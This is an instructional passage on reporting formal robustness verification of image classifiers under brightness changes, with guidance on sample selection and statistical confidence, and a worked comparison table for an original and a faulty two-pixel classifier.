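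Results for each image are more useful than an average. If the proof reaches a brightness offset of 0.6 on 25 photographs and fails immediately on another 25, the average is 0.3, the same as if it reached 0.3 on all 50. If the application needs 0.2, half the photographs pass in the first case and all of them in the second. Timeouts need a separate column, because a longer run might prove some of those cases.

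Anyone reporting results must explain how they chose the images. For the competition's CIFAR-100 benchmark, the α,β-CROWN team removed every image that a basic version of CROWN could verify, to make the problems harder. This is sensible for comparing tools, but the share of the remaining images that a tool verifies is a poor guide to how it would do on ordinary photographs. Leaving out misclassified photographs makes the set easier, so the report should give the number of images before and after any selection.

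Each certificate covers a single image, so certifying 50 or 200 photographs does not prove that the next one would pass. If the photographs are a random sample, however, the results support a statistical estimate. When all 50 pass, we can say with 95% confidence that at least 94% of photographs from the same source would pass. When all 200 pass, the figure is 98.5%. The estimate may no longer hold if the source changes, for example with a new camera or a different season.

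Running the verifier on each new photograph would avoid the need for statistics, but VeeP took about eight minutes per CIFAR-10 image for brightness alone. Verification would also prove only that the network's classification stays the same as the brightness changes. Because the new photograph is unlabelled, that classification could be wrong throughout.

The report should also state the intended use, which determines how much an unresolved range matters. For their runway study, the homography engineers followed 2024 recommendations from the American and European aviation regulators and chose a low-criticality task, in which the pilot still decides whether to continue the approach.

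### A worked report

Here is a report for the two-pixel classifiers. The property to verify in both cases was stability when the image (0.4, 0.6) is brightened by an offset b from 0 to 0.4, with pixel values capped at 1. The verifier used linear bounds and a transformation layer.

| | Original | Faulty variant |
|---|---|---|
| Image | One, chosen by hand | The same |
| Pieces proved | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.18 and 0.22 to 0.4 |
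| Lowest margin proved | 0.05 | 0.01 on each piece |
| Certified range, starting at 0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Lowest margin in that range with half a step of rounding per pixel | 0.046 | 0.008 |
| Offsets searched | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | The same |
| Attack bound | No failure found | 0.2 |
| Failing image | None | (0.6, 0.8), margin −0.01 |
| Unresolved | Nothing | 0.18 to 0.22, except the failure at 0.2 |
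| Timeouts | None | None |
| Decision on the request | Accept | Reject |

The 32-bit rounding errors are below 0.000001 in both calculations, far smaller than the proved margins. The reviewer could still accept the faulty variant for offsets up to 0.18. The piece from 0.22 to 0.4 does not extend that range, because gradually brightening the image leads through the failures before reaching it.

The failures begin at 0.19, so narrower pieces could extend the certified range almost that far. If the tester had used the earlier grid of six offsets, the attack row would read "no failure found" for both classifiers. The faulty variant would then have an unresolved interval and no failing image, and the reviewer would have to ask for a finer search before calling it unsafe.
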